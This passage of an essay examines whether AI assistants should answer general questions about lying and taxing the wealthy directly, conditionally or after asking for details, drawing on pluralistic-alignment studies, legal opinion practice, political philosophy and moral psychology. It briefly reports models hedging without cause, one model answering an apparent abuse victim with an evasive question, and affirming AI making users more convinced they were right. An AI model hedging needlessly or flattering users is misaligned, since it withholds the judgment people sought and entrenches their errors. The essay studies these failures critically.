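But most people hold more than one of these views to some degree, and three separate conditions don't show how to combine the results. A Q&A from Harvard's Ash Center argues that models answering moral questions should explain the trade-offs and how much weight they give each value. In the tax example, the assistant could add that someone who cares about both property rights and poverty might accept a small increase with a clear purpose but reject a large one.

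Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, introduced the idea of an AI answer that covers the whole range of reasonable views. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people of various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They call the set of all reasonable answers the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A reply is "Overton-pluralistic" if it includes every answer in the window or combines them all. "Yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers to the tax question by this definition, so a reply that argued only for "yes" would not be Overton-pluralistic.

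Sorensen and colleagues worry that a model which picks one reasonable answer may pick it arbitrarily or with a bias. A survey of views avoids this by presenting them all. A conditional answer can do the same, and it also shows what each view implies, so users can start from a value they hold and reach a verdict.

Under this definition, a view can count as reasonable because many people hold it, even if the evidence for it is poor. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions, such as safety rules, and admit that a badly drawn window could create false balance. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that evaluators should measure both coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the views people actually support that appear in the reply, and validity is the share of the views in the reply that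 people actually support. Suppose people support four views of a tax, and a reply lists six views, three of which are among the four. Its coverage is 3/4, but its validity is only 3/6. A model could raise its coverage by listing every opinion it could think of, but this would lower its validity.

Models have covered much less than the full range of views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans for their views on 60 contested questions and had them rate how well replies from eight models, dating from 2024 and 2025, represented those views. The researchers grouped people by which of one another's statements they agreed with, and counted a group's view as covered if the group's average rating of the reply was at least 4 out of 5. On average, the replies covered about 39% of the views, and combining all eight models' replies would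 have covered only 69%. These figures may understate what the replies contained, because people can feel unrepresented by a reply that does mention their view.

### Opinions on stated assumptions

Lawyers often give conditional answers. When a business deal closes, one side's lawyers may give the other side a "closing opinion", a letter answering specific legal questions about the deal. The American Bar Association's *Statement of Opinion Practices* (2017) allows the lawyers to rely on assumptions, because they won't know every relevant fact. They needn't mention the most general assumptions, such as that the signatures are genuine, but they must state some others. They shouldn't rely on an unstated assumption they know is false, or give an opinion they recognize will mislead the recipient.

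These rules also work well for assistants. An assistant can assume, without saying so, that the friend understands what people tell them, but it should state the condition that the friend can no longer act on the truth. If the user has already mentioned that the friend will sign a contract tomorrow, an answer that assumes it's too late to act would be misleading, even with the assumption stated. However, an assistant's user has to question the assumptions alone, whereas the recipient of a closing opinion usually has a lawyer to do it.

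The Statement also helps to distinguish a useful conditional answer from an empty "it depends". A simple test is whether each branch reaches a verdict. "It depends on your motive and the consequences" fails because it gives no verdict. In Business Law Today's *Customary Practice and Diligence in Legal Opinion Letters, and Cross-Border Comparisons*, one speaker describes German lawyers' opinions as reasoned analysis "often coming to no conclusion at all". An opinion without a conclusion would also fail the test.

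But "If the lie is justified, it's fine, and if it isn't, it's wrong" passes this test and is still useless. Under the Statement, lawyers shouldn't base an opinion on a factual claim that amounts to the legal conclusion. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a benchmark for ambiguous factual questions, similarly requires that the preconditions of an answer must not directly answer the question. The test should therefore also ask whether the user could tell that a condition holds without already knowing the verdict. "If the tax is fair, yes" fails this second part, while "If most of the money would come from people with over $10 million, yes" passes because someone can check it.

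Some of the hedging in models' replies may be empty. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's experiment with 900 trials, found that models hedged much less when the prompt demanded an answer. This is thin evidence, but a demand adds no facts about the situation, so missing facts probably weren't the reason for the hedges it removed.

### Length, difficulty and flattering branches

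Even a well-chosen conditional answer is longer than "Usually, yes," but if it gives the usual case first, a reader in a hurry can stop there. Asking a clarifying question and then answering may take longer overall. People using a voice assistant can't skim, so one exception may be enough for them.

A more serious objection is that the user still has to decide which branch applies, and this may be the hard part. The assistant can make it easier by stating conditions the user can observe. "If she hasn't sent the manuscript to publishers yet" is easier to apply than "if the truth would be useful to her". If the user doesn't know that either, they couldn't have answered a clarifying question about it.

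A conditional answer is a poor choice once the user has supplied the decisive facts. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models with the top-rated replies to 11,565 posts on an online forum. In one post, a woman's partner was tracking her location and restricting her friendships. The top reply called this abuse and told her to leave, whereas a model asked whether she had tried talking openly about her feelings. The forum's advice leaned only slightly towards confident statements over hedged ones, and forum users can be confidently wrong. But someone in that position needs a judgment of what she has described, and a list of conditions would have helped her little more than the model's question did.

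Users may also choose the branch that flatters them. Someone who lied to avoid embarrassment can decide they were protecting their friend, and then read that such lies are all right. KALW (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which people who had interacted with an affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right than people who had used a non-affirming one, and 10% less willing to apologize, fix the situation or change their behaviour. A conditional answer could have a similar effect if a user treats the kindest branch as the assistant's opinion of them.

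Clarifying questions don't remove this risk, since the same user could tell the assistant that the lie was kind, but they do let the assistant ask a follow-up. In a conditional answer, the assistant can choose conditions that are hard for users to interpret in their own favor. According to Chicago Booth, Levine often finds that people who lie think it's acceptable while the people they lie to disagree, but the two sides largely agree when a lie clearly prevents unnecessary harm. So the assistant could write "if your friend would thank you for it after learning everything" instead of "if you meant well".

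### How people rate hedged and balanced replies

If people dislike hedging, a conditional answer could be sound and still unpopular. The closest experiments have tested cautious wording, refusals and balanced replies.

Hedges seem to help when they are in the right place. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that when only an AI's wrong statements were hedged, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of its correct statements hardly changed. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, some were attached to correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. General warnings are less specific. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that 384 people who saw warnings about the risks of AI health information rated their trust in it at 2.73 out of 5, against 3.13 for 116 people who saw none. A conditional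 answer resembles a well-placed hedge because it shows the user where the uncertainty lies, but a badly chosen condition could make people doubt a correct verdict.

People also like to get some kind of answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate replies to 18 factual questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped only if refusals were infrequent. Users might react to an empty "it depends" much as they do to a refusal, but a conditional answer at least gives them a verdict for each condition.

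The most relevant study for the tax question is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 political issues, one of which was whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, participants rated one AI reply without knowing which model wrote it. Some replies argued for one side, while the balanced ones gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

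| Reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Balance therefore had only a small downside compared with agreeing with the reader, and a far smaller one than arguing against them. One participant liked the balanced reply on taxes because it was short and "did not favor either viewpoint". The downside was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion, and some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

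These balanced replies summarized different views. Adding what follows from each view might raise approval, because the reply would be more useful, or lower it, because readers would have to examine their own values. Participants rated how much they approved of a reply, so the scores don't show whether it helped anyone make up their mind about taxes.

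## The case for answering the general question as asked

Some people who ask a general question want a general answer. A voter has to judge a tax policy that will apply to millions of people, and a legislator has to write one. A student writing about honesty needs a principle to defend or attack, and someone who has always believed that lying to a friend is wrong may want to test that belief against arguments. If the assistant asks either of these last two "What was the lie about?", it changes the subject from whether lying is wrong to whether a particular lie was wrong.

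Advocates of general answers also claim that leaving out details can improve an answer, because people can tell from the details which side of a question they are on, and because details can make an unusual case look normal.

### Choosing a principle without knowing whom it favours

People have a reason to like principles that suit their own situation, such as ones that protect their fortune or excuse a lie they have just told. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their social position, their wealth, their talents or even what they want out of life, so they can't pick principles that favour themselves.

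The veil suits the lie question well because, as Levine found, liars and the people they deceive often judge the lie differently. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be either, so they would have to weigh the convenience of telling a lie against the chance of being the friend who believes it.

Impartial people can still disagree. The economist John Harsanyi had a similar idea in 1953 but drew a different conclusion from it. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size, and two tax policies would give them these levels of well-being:

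| Policy | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10 | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| Higher taxes on the wealthy | 20 | 50 | 95 | 55 |

Harsanyi thought that someone with an equal chance of landing in any position would choose the highest average, which here means lower taxes. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which means higher taxes. Neither chooser is biased, because neither knows which group they will join.

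An assistant that gets a question with no details is behind a partial veil of ignorance. If it doesn't know whether the user is rich, it can't lean towards what a rich user would like to hear, though it may be able to guess the user's wealth from earlier messages.

A general answer can also be the same for every user, which makes it easier to criticize in public. A journalist can put the tax question to an assistant, publish the reply and ask economists to criticize it, and the developer can try to fix any faults they find. If the assistant asks about each user's finances first, two neighbours may get opposite answers, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the difference comes from their circumstances or from flattery. One drawback of a uniform answer is that a mistake reaches everyone who asks. The answer also has to be fairly abstract, since "the top rate should rise" may be right in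 one country and wrong in another, while "the rich should pay a larger share of their income than the poor" could hold in both.

The argument from impartiality still allows some knowledge. Rawls let the people behind the veil know general facts about economics and psychology, and they could well choose a principle with an exception for lies that save lives. An assistant could likewise stay impartial while asking whether a lie hid a danger. But users tell the story from their own point of view, so the assistant also learns which verdict would please them.

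### Why one case is a poor guide to a rule

Frankfurter wanted courts to wait for a real dispute. The law professor Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argued that a real dispute may do more to distort a judge's view than to inform it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a court decides a case and gives its reasons, it also makes a rule for later cases.
2. A good rule has to suit the whole range of later cases, so the judge must estimate what they will be like.
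3. The case in front of the judge seems more typical than it is.
4. The judge therefore tends to make a rule that fits this case well and many later ones badly.

The third step draws on psychology. If a hurricane struck last week, people buying insurance will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years, because the recent one comes to mind easily. Knowing about this bias may not prevent it. In experiments on "anchoring", the first example or number that people see pulls their later estimates towards it, even when the experimenters tell them to ignore it. A judge also has to settle the dispute at hand, and so has a reason to prefer whichever rule gives the right result in that case.

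One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued a newspaper for libel over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win such suits only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. According to Schauer, no other country adopted this rule in the next forty years. He thinks the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule without those facts in front of them, though he doesn't say the rule is wrong. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court had to decide when expert testimony is admissible. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on a manufacturing or design defect, although the tyre was bald and badly repaired. Schauer thinks the Court wrote a rule for bogus experts without knowing how common they are. He admits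 that his own examples may be unrepresentative too, so they are better evidence that the distortion happens than of how often it happens.

An assistant could also make the mistake of basing a general rule on a rare case. Suppose a user says her dying friend asked whether his estranged son had forgiven him, and she said yes although it wasn't true. The assistant might reasonably tell her that she did nothing wrong. But if it adds that kindness matters more than honesty between friends, she may later apply that rule to another friend who is about to put their savings into a hopeless business.

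Hearing about many cases doesn't necessarily help, because the cases that reach a court are not a random sample. People seldom go to trial when the existing rule makes the result obvious, so judges mostly see disputes where it doesn't. Schauer points out that a rule that is right 99% of the time can look bad to a court that hears only the other 1%. An assistant could get a similarly skewed sample of lies. Suppose "don't lie to your friends" gives the right verdict on 950 lies out of 1,000, and people ask the assistant about half of the 50 exceptions but only 2% of the rest. The assistant then hears about 25 exceptions and 19 ordinary lies, so the rule seems to fail more often than not.

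Unlike a court's ruling, an assistant's reply to one user sets no precedent for the next. The assistant can tell the woman that her lie was fine and stop there, much as Schauer advises judges to decide narrowly until they have seen more cases. His argument therefore counts against using the details of one lie to answer a question about lying in general, but not against asking about a lie in order to judge that lie. Many people who ask the general question want to know about lying in general.

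Schauer also concedes that people who make rules without a real case may imagine one, and that the imagined case can mislead them too. For example, an assistant that thinks of a surprise party when someone mentions lying will be too lenient about it. Schauer suspects that real cases distort more, but offers this only as a hypothesis for others to test. The law professor Emily Sherwin, replying to him in *Judges as Rulemakers*, found his warning very persuasive but thought he might be too hard on judge-made law as a whole. Still, Schauer notes that if real cases mislead even some of the time, the argument against advisory opinions is weaker than Frankfurter thought.

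### Leaving facts out and assuming false ones

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes abstraction from idealization. Abstraction leaves a fact out, so that the reasoning doesn't depend on whether it is true, while idealization assumes something false about the people or countries under discussion. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), she argues that critics of abstract theories confuse the two. Their criticism resembles a common complaint about general answers, that they ignore how people really live. Burke, Bentham, Hegel and Marx seldom agreed, but all of them criticized theories of rights for being too abstract, as O'Neill observed in *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987).

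"Don't deceive your friends" is abstract. It leaves out the friends' ages and how long they have known each other, so it can apply to all friends. "Always tell your friends the truth, because they'll take it well" is idealized, because some friends will take it badly. Similarly, "people with more money should pay more tax" leaves out tax avoidance, whereas "doubling the rate will double the revenue" assumes there won't be any.

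O'Neill argues that abstraction can't be a fault in itself, because everyone who uses language has to abstract to some extent. She objects instead to theories that assume perfectly rational people who don't depend on anyone, and then treat real people as defective when they don't match. She finds this fault in Rawls, who at one point treats the people behind the veil of ignorance as heads or representatives of families. This takes for granted that one member of a family can fairly speak for the rest, so the question of whether families treat women justly never comes up. The veil can't correct a false picture of society when everyone behind it shares that picture.

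O'Neill also uses an abstract argument to answer something close to the lie question. She asks which principles everyone could adopt at once. A few people can deceive others because most people still trust what they hear. If everyone made deception their basic principle, nobody would trust anyone and deception would no longer work. She concludes that justice requires people to reject deception as a basic principle. She doesn't mention any particular liar, friend or lie, and she assumes only that people share a world and affect one another.

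Someone who rejects deception as a basic principle must still decide whether to praise a friend's dull novel. O'Neill accepts this and says that principles never determine their own applications. She argues for the abstract principle first, then uses judgment to apply it to a particular context. In applying it, she pays special attention to vulnerable people, who are easier to deceive and are therefore owed more as a matter of justice. An assistant could follow this alternative to particularism by giving everyone the principle first, then discussing the friend's situation with users who want to.

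The philosopher Charles Mills, in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), agreed with O'Neill about idealization and drew a harsher conclusion. He criticized "ideal theory" for relying on idealization "to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual" (quoted in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology*). He argued that a philosophy of justice that says little about racism, sexism and class obscures injustice, partly because it reflects the experience of people who have suffered least from them.

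This is a serious objection to many general answers. "People are entitled to keep what they have fairly earned" sounds neutral as a reply to the tax question, but on its own it will tend to favour the people who gained if some families built their wealth on slavery or seized land while the law kept others from buying property at all. The reply only leaves out this history, but most readers will assume that present fortunes are fair, so the omission has the same effect as a false assumption. General advice about lying can have the same problem. "Friends should be honest with each other about who they are" is easier for most people to follow than for a gay man whose friends might report him to the police.

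Mills wanted to keep principles. Like O'Neill, he wanted to avoid particularism and relativism, and he thought abstractions that don't idealize could help. Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, doubts this because power influences whose experiences people treat as important. If Kong is right, O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealization protects against bias less than it seems to, since someone still has to choose which facts to leave out.

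None of this gives an assistant much reason to ask the user questions. The facts Mills wanted philosophers to consider are about societies, and an assistant can find them in history books and statistics. His criticism is a reason to give general answers that take account of more of these facts. For the tax question, that might mean saying how people in the country got their wealth before saying what they are entitled to keep.

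### The nuclear weapons opinion

In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether to answer a very abstract question from the UN General Assembly. The Assembly had asked in December 1994 whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The question came from a campaign by groups of lawyers, doctors and peace activists, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

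The United States urged the Court not to answer, calling the question "vague and abstract" and saying that an answer would give the Assembly no practical help. Britain, France, Germany and others also argued against answering. The Court replied that advisory opinions exist to give legal advice, not to settle disputes, and that it could answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise". It said it could apply the existing rules without writing "scenarios" for different kinds of weapon. When some states complained that the Assembly hadn't said what it wanted the opinion for, the Court answered that the Assembly had the right to decide for itself whether an opinion would be useful. A user who asks an assistant about lying could likewise argue that they can judge whether a general answer would be useful without first explaining why they ask.

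Thirteen of the fourteen judges voted to answer. They then gave a reply in several parts:

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule of international law specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule bans it completely | 11 to 3 |
| Any threat or use must respect the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally break that law, but the Court can't say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, decided by the President's casting vote |

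The Court left the extreme case open partly because it lacked facts. Some states had defended limited uses, and Britain had mentioned a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas. But none of these states had said exactly what circumstances would justify such a use, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court also did not have enough information to conclude that every use would be illegal.

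Advocates of general answers can point out that the Court said a good deal about an abstract question. It gave a judgment about the usual case, stated a requirement for every case, and named the one situation it couldn't decide. It had said in advance that an incomplete answer is different from a refusal.

Advocates of asking first can reply that the Court could not reach an answer at the point where it lacked facts, and that this was the case that matters most, when a state's survival is at stake. A government thinking of using nuclear weapons would very likely say it was in that position. "Usually, no" gives little guidance to someone who believes they are the exception, as many people do when they are about to lie to a friend.

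But the Court did ask. Twenty-eight states sent written statements, and the judges questioned the participants at the hearings. They still didn't learn what would justify a limited use, perhaps because nobody can describe in detail a war that hasn't happened. In this respect the nuclear question is more like the tax question than the lie question.

The opinion is also somewhat like a conditional answer, with one branch for the usual case and one for extreme self-defence. The second branch reaches no verdict, but it is more useful than a bare "it depends" because the Court said which case was open and what it would have needed to know. An assistant that can't settle whether a tax would drive away investment could do the same.

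People tend to drop the qualifications from general verdicts when they repeat them. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, begins by saying that the Court ruled nuclear weapons "generally illegal", and makes clear further down that the ruling was about using them or threatening to use them. A user who reads "lying to a friend is usually wrong" may remember only that it's wrong. If the exception matters, the assistant should put it in the same sentence as the rule.

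### A verdict or a survey of views

The case for answering as asked covers both verdicts and surveys of views, but they help in different ways.

A verdict shows how the assistant weighs the considerations. An assistant that calls a white lie to a friend "usually wrong, because friends rely on each other's word" implies that trust normally matters more than sparing someone's feelings. A person testing their own view can look for a counterexample, and finding one teaches them something about the principle as well as the assistant. A legislator who has already heard the arguments may mainly want to know which is stronger. However, people may adopt the verdict without examining the reasons, especially if the assistant gives no sign that anyone disagrees.

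A survey is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know the arguments. A voter who has only heard that the rich should pay their share can learn why others worry about investment, and a student can see which positions an essay ought to discuss. A survey leaves the choice to the reader but gives little help in making it, and it can create false balance. It is also harder to criticize in public, because critics can complain that it omits a view or describes one unfairly, but it has no conclusion for them to prove wrong.

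The International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons describes the view that some uses could be lawful and the view that none could, explains why the Court couldn't fully accept either, and then gives its finding about the usual case. If the judges had stopped after describing the two views, the General Assembly would have learned little, since its own members had supplied the arguments. Similarly, someone who has followed a tax debate for months gains little from a summary of it.

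The Court also showed its disagreements by publishing the votes and a declaration, separate opinion or dissent from each of the fourteen judges. An assistant can similarly say how confident it is and give the best argument against its own answer. On taxes it might write, "Yes, moderately, because the people with the most can pay more with the least hardship. The best argument against this is that they may invest less, and if that effect is large, I'm probably wrong."

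How far an assistant should survey competing views rather than answer directly depends on the question. Most people agree that lying to a friend is usually wrong, so a survey that gives equal space to Kant and his opponents could make the ordinary case seem more doubtful than it is. People disagree much more about taxing the wealthy, so a survey is the safer first reply there, provided the assistant says which factual claims are supported by good evidence.

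## Whether people judge better about particular cases than in the abstract

Toulmin's commissioners agreed about particular cases and disagreed about principles. By contrast, nearly all the American voters in a survey published in 1960 accepted the principles of democracy, but many refused to apply them to particular cases. Agreement alone doesn't show that either group judged well. For an assistant, the important question is whether thinking about a particular case improves people's judgments or only changes them.

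A detail can change a verdict by supplying a decisive fact, as the employee's wedding did for many people in Levine's experiment about the manager's lie. It can also change how people react without giving them a new reason. An assistant that asks "What was the lie about?" may produce both effects, because the reply contains facts and turns a general question into a story about someone. To study the second effect, researchers try to hold the relevant facts constant and vary only how concrete the question is.

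### Responsibility in a determined universe

The best-known experiment of this kind is about free will. Determinism is the view that earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Incompatibilists think nobody could be morally responsible if determinism were true, while compatibilists think people still could be.

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described two imaginary universes to students at the University of Utah. Universe A is fully deterministic, and Universe B is deterministic except for human decisions. More than 90% of the students thought that Universe B was more like ours. Some then answered the general question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who wants to be with his secretary and sets up a device that burns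 down his house with his wife and three children inside.

Among students asked the general question, 86% said that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, while 72% of those who read about Bill said he was fully responsible. The two answers contradict each other, because Bill lives in Universe A. Each student saw only one question, but if the two groups were alike, at least 58% of the students were inclined to give both answers.

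The original samples were small, with only 41 students in one comparison, but the result has held up. In *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, Cova and Martinez (2024) ran a similar study with 764 Americans, about half of whom answered questions about Universe A. They found a smaller but still wide gap.

| Study | Whom people judged in Universe A | Share who thought they were, or could be, responsible |
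|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Knobe | People in general | 14% |
| | Bill, who burns his family to death | 72% |
| | Bill, in a one-sentence version in which he stabs them | 50% |
| Cova and Martinez | People in general | 28% |
| | Bill, who kills his family | 67% |

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a review by Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), reports that between 63% and 75% of participants in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia gave the incompatibilist answer to the general question. When researchers in 20 countries asked about a concrete case much like Bill's, people mostly blamed the wrongdoer.

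### Does emotion distort the answer?

Nichols and Knobe thought the most likely explanation was that emotion distorts the concrete answer. On this account, most people believe that nobody can be responsible in Universe A, but their horror at what Bill did stops them from applying that belief. To test this, they asked about two particular people, one of whom had done something much more upsetting. Only 23% of students thought that a habitual tax cheat in Universe A could be fully responsible, compared with 64% for a serial rapist. In Universe B the figures were 89% and 95%, as Inarimori and colleagues report. The crimes also differ in seriousness, so emotion may not explain the whole gap. But anger can affect judgments about things that didn't cause it. In a study by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, people who had just watched a video of a bully beating up a teenager held other people more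 responsible for unrelated acts of negligence.

The opposite explanation is that the concrete answer shows people's real competence. Some people whose illness blunts their emotions give bizarre answers to moral questions, which suggests that feelings are part of the ability to judge. People may also judge cases well without being able to state the principles behind their judgments, so someone could be right about Bill and still have a bad theory of responsibility. Nichols and Knobe compare this to language, where asking people about the principles of syntax would be a poor way to find out how well they speak.

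Emotion might also both help and distort judgment. Nichols and Knobe give the example of judging whether a poem is moving, which you can't do without feeling something. But if your best friend wrote the poem, your feelings about the friend can mislead you. Similarly, someone who hears that a friend was deceived may need some sympathy to see what was wrong with the lie, but may judge it too harshly if they already dislike the liar.

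Later research suggests that emotion explains only a small part of the gap. Florian Cova and colleagues gave the same questions to patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion. If horror at Bill's crime caused the gap, these patients should have shown a smaller one, but they answered much as healthy people did. In *Moral responsibility and free will* (2014), Feltz and Cova combined 30 published and unpublished studies and found that emotional reactions had only a small effect.

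### Memory, broken rules and misreadings

In *Abstract + concrete = paradox* (2008), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed an explanation that doesn't rely on emotion. He suggested that people have separate abstract and concrete ways of thinking, modelled on two kinds of memory. Semantic memory stores general facts in something like sentences, and episodic memory stores experiences. A general question brings up a stored rule, such as "if something made you do it, you aren't responsible". This rule works well in everyday life. If someone bumps your arm and you spill coffee on a stranger, the spill isn't your fault. But the rule works badly for someone who pours hot coffee on a stranger for fun and then blames the laws of nature. On this account, people answering the general question rely on a rule of thumb they would drop if they pictured the coffee-pourer.

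Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, object that the theory doesn't explain why concrete thinking should lead to more blame, since a vivid description of a woman slowly buttering her bread in the hallway wouldn't make anyone hold her more responsible. They propose instead that people believe someone must be responsible whenever a rule is broken. In one study they cite, a man in a determined world either kills his wife or gives a large sum to an orphanage. People held the killer more responsible than that world's inhabitants in general, but the difference wasn't significant for the donor. But Cova and Martinez point out that it is easy to design cases in which someone breaks a moral rule and people don't hold them responsible.

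Some of the gap may come from misunderstanding. In a determined universe, earlier events cause people's wishes and decisions, but these still affect what people do. Many participants take determinism to mean that decisions make no difference, an error researchers call "bypassing". In Cova and Martinez's study, 65% of the people who read about Bill rejected bypassing, but only 29% of those who got the general question did. Someone who thinks that decisions do nothing has a good reason to deny responsibility, but they aren't answering the question the researchers meant to ask.

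This is some of the best evidence that a concrete case can improve judgment, because bypassing is a plain misreading of the description. People may lose track of decisions more easily when thinking about a whole universe than when they have just read that Bill decided to kill his family. But the concrete version may encourage the opposite mistake, which is to think that decisions in Universe A could have been different even if everything before them had been the same. Only 69% of the people who read about Bill rejected that idea, compared with 89% of those who read the abstract version. Cova and Martinez suspect that some people misread those items. They also asked how often John, who orders French fries, would do so if a time traveller went back to watch him a hundred times. The two groups did about equally well, with 79% of the abstract group and 75% of the concrete group correctly answering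 that he would order fries every time.

### Democratic principles and their application

Bill's case made people abandon a theory that few of them had probably thought about before, whereas *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960) tested principles that Americans had heard all their lives. Prothro and Grigg interviewed a random 1% of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They first asked about general statements, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy." Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each one.

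They then asked about ten specific applications. Fewer than 90% of the voters gave the democratic answer on every one of the ten, and fewer than half gave it on several. In both cities, most people thought that only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on projects paid for by taxes, and that a Communist who had legally won an election for mayor shouldn't take office. Most people in Tallahassee would also have limited some votes to the well informed and stopped a Communist from making a speech. In Tallahassee, 42% thought that a Black person shouldn't be allowed to run for mayor.

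Prothro and Grigg treated these answers as failures to follow the principles through. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, then they should have a vote on how taxes are spent. This conclusion follows only if the principle has no exceptions. Some voters may have accepted equal influence as a general rule that allows exceptions, and thought a referendum on spending was one. Others may have feared that a Communist mayor would use the office to undermine elections. Prothro and Grigg conceded that there could be good arguments for restricting the vote, and claimed only that a restriction contradicts the unqualified principle.

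The voters who would have kept Black candidates off the ballot are much harder to defend. They accepted that public officials should be chosen by majority vote, and no plausible exception to that principle depends on a candidate's race. The principle was right and their judgment about the particular case was prejudiced, so they would have given a better answer if asked only whether everyone should have an equal say.

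Education made the biggest difference to the answers, even after Prothro and Grigg took account of income and city. They thought educated people were more familiar with what the principles implied. But education didn't close the gap, since 76% of the highly educated in Ann Arbor and 82% in Tallahassee still wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects.

The survey is more than 65 years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to what Americans think now. Its respondents also came from communities with many highly educated voters, and its questions concerned groups that were then especially unpopular. It is mainly useful as a counterexample to Toulmin's experience. The results may differ because his commissioners discussed each case at length and compared it with clearer ones, while the voters gave quick answers to an interviewer. If so, casuistry may depend more on comparing cases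 than on how concrete they are.

### Explaining how a policy would work

An assistant can also make a political question more concrete by asking the user to think through how a policy would work. For example, it might ask someone who supports higher taxes on the wealthy to explain, step by step, how the government would value people's fortunes and collect the money.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, found that people's views on a policy became more moderate after they tried to explain how it works. People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which is called the "illusion of explanatory depth". Trying to explain the policy made participants realize that they understood it less well than they had thought. Listing reasons for their position didn't have this effect. The finding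 would have been useful for an assistant, because "How would it work?" is an easy question to ask and doesn't pry into anyone's life.

Later tests have not reproduced the effect on people's views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated two of the experiments in preregistered studies with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but none of the main effects was statistically significant. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, also failed to reproduce the moderating effect. According to FORRT, a database of replications, their participants who had put their understanding into words took more extreme positions.

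So the exercise seems to make people humbler about what they know without changing what they want. That might still be useful, since a user who discovers that they can't explain how a wealth tax would work may be more willing to look it up. There is also some evidence for giving people facts directly. *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025) describes a study that paid people to learn facts about gun control. If teaching people facts works better than asking them to explain what they already believe, an assistant should spend more of its reply on the evidence about taxes and less on questioning the user.

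Even a reliable moderating effect wouldn't have shown that people's judgment had improved, because the moderate position on a policy can be wrong. For example, someone who strongly opposed slavery in 1850 wouldn't have judged better by becoming less sure.

### One victim or many

Advocates of general answers have often relied on the "identifiable victim effect", people's tendency to give more help to one identified person than to victims they know only as numbers. If this effect is real, details can make people care more without giving them a reason to.

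*Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports the purest test, which identified victims without giving any information about them, since people might respond to the information. In this laboratory study, participants could compensate others who had lost money. They were more willing to do so when the losers had already been picked than when they were about to be picked, although they learned nothing about who the losers were. The same seems to be true of punishment. Mandelbaum and Ripley describe a later experiment in which people could pay to punish someone who had kept money instead of sharing it with the group. They chose harsher punishments if they had already drawn the person's number from the pool, even though they learned nothing about the person from it.

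In a series of field experiments on donations, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, taught people about the tendency to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. People then gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, which made their giving more consistent but reduced the total.

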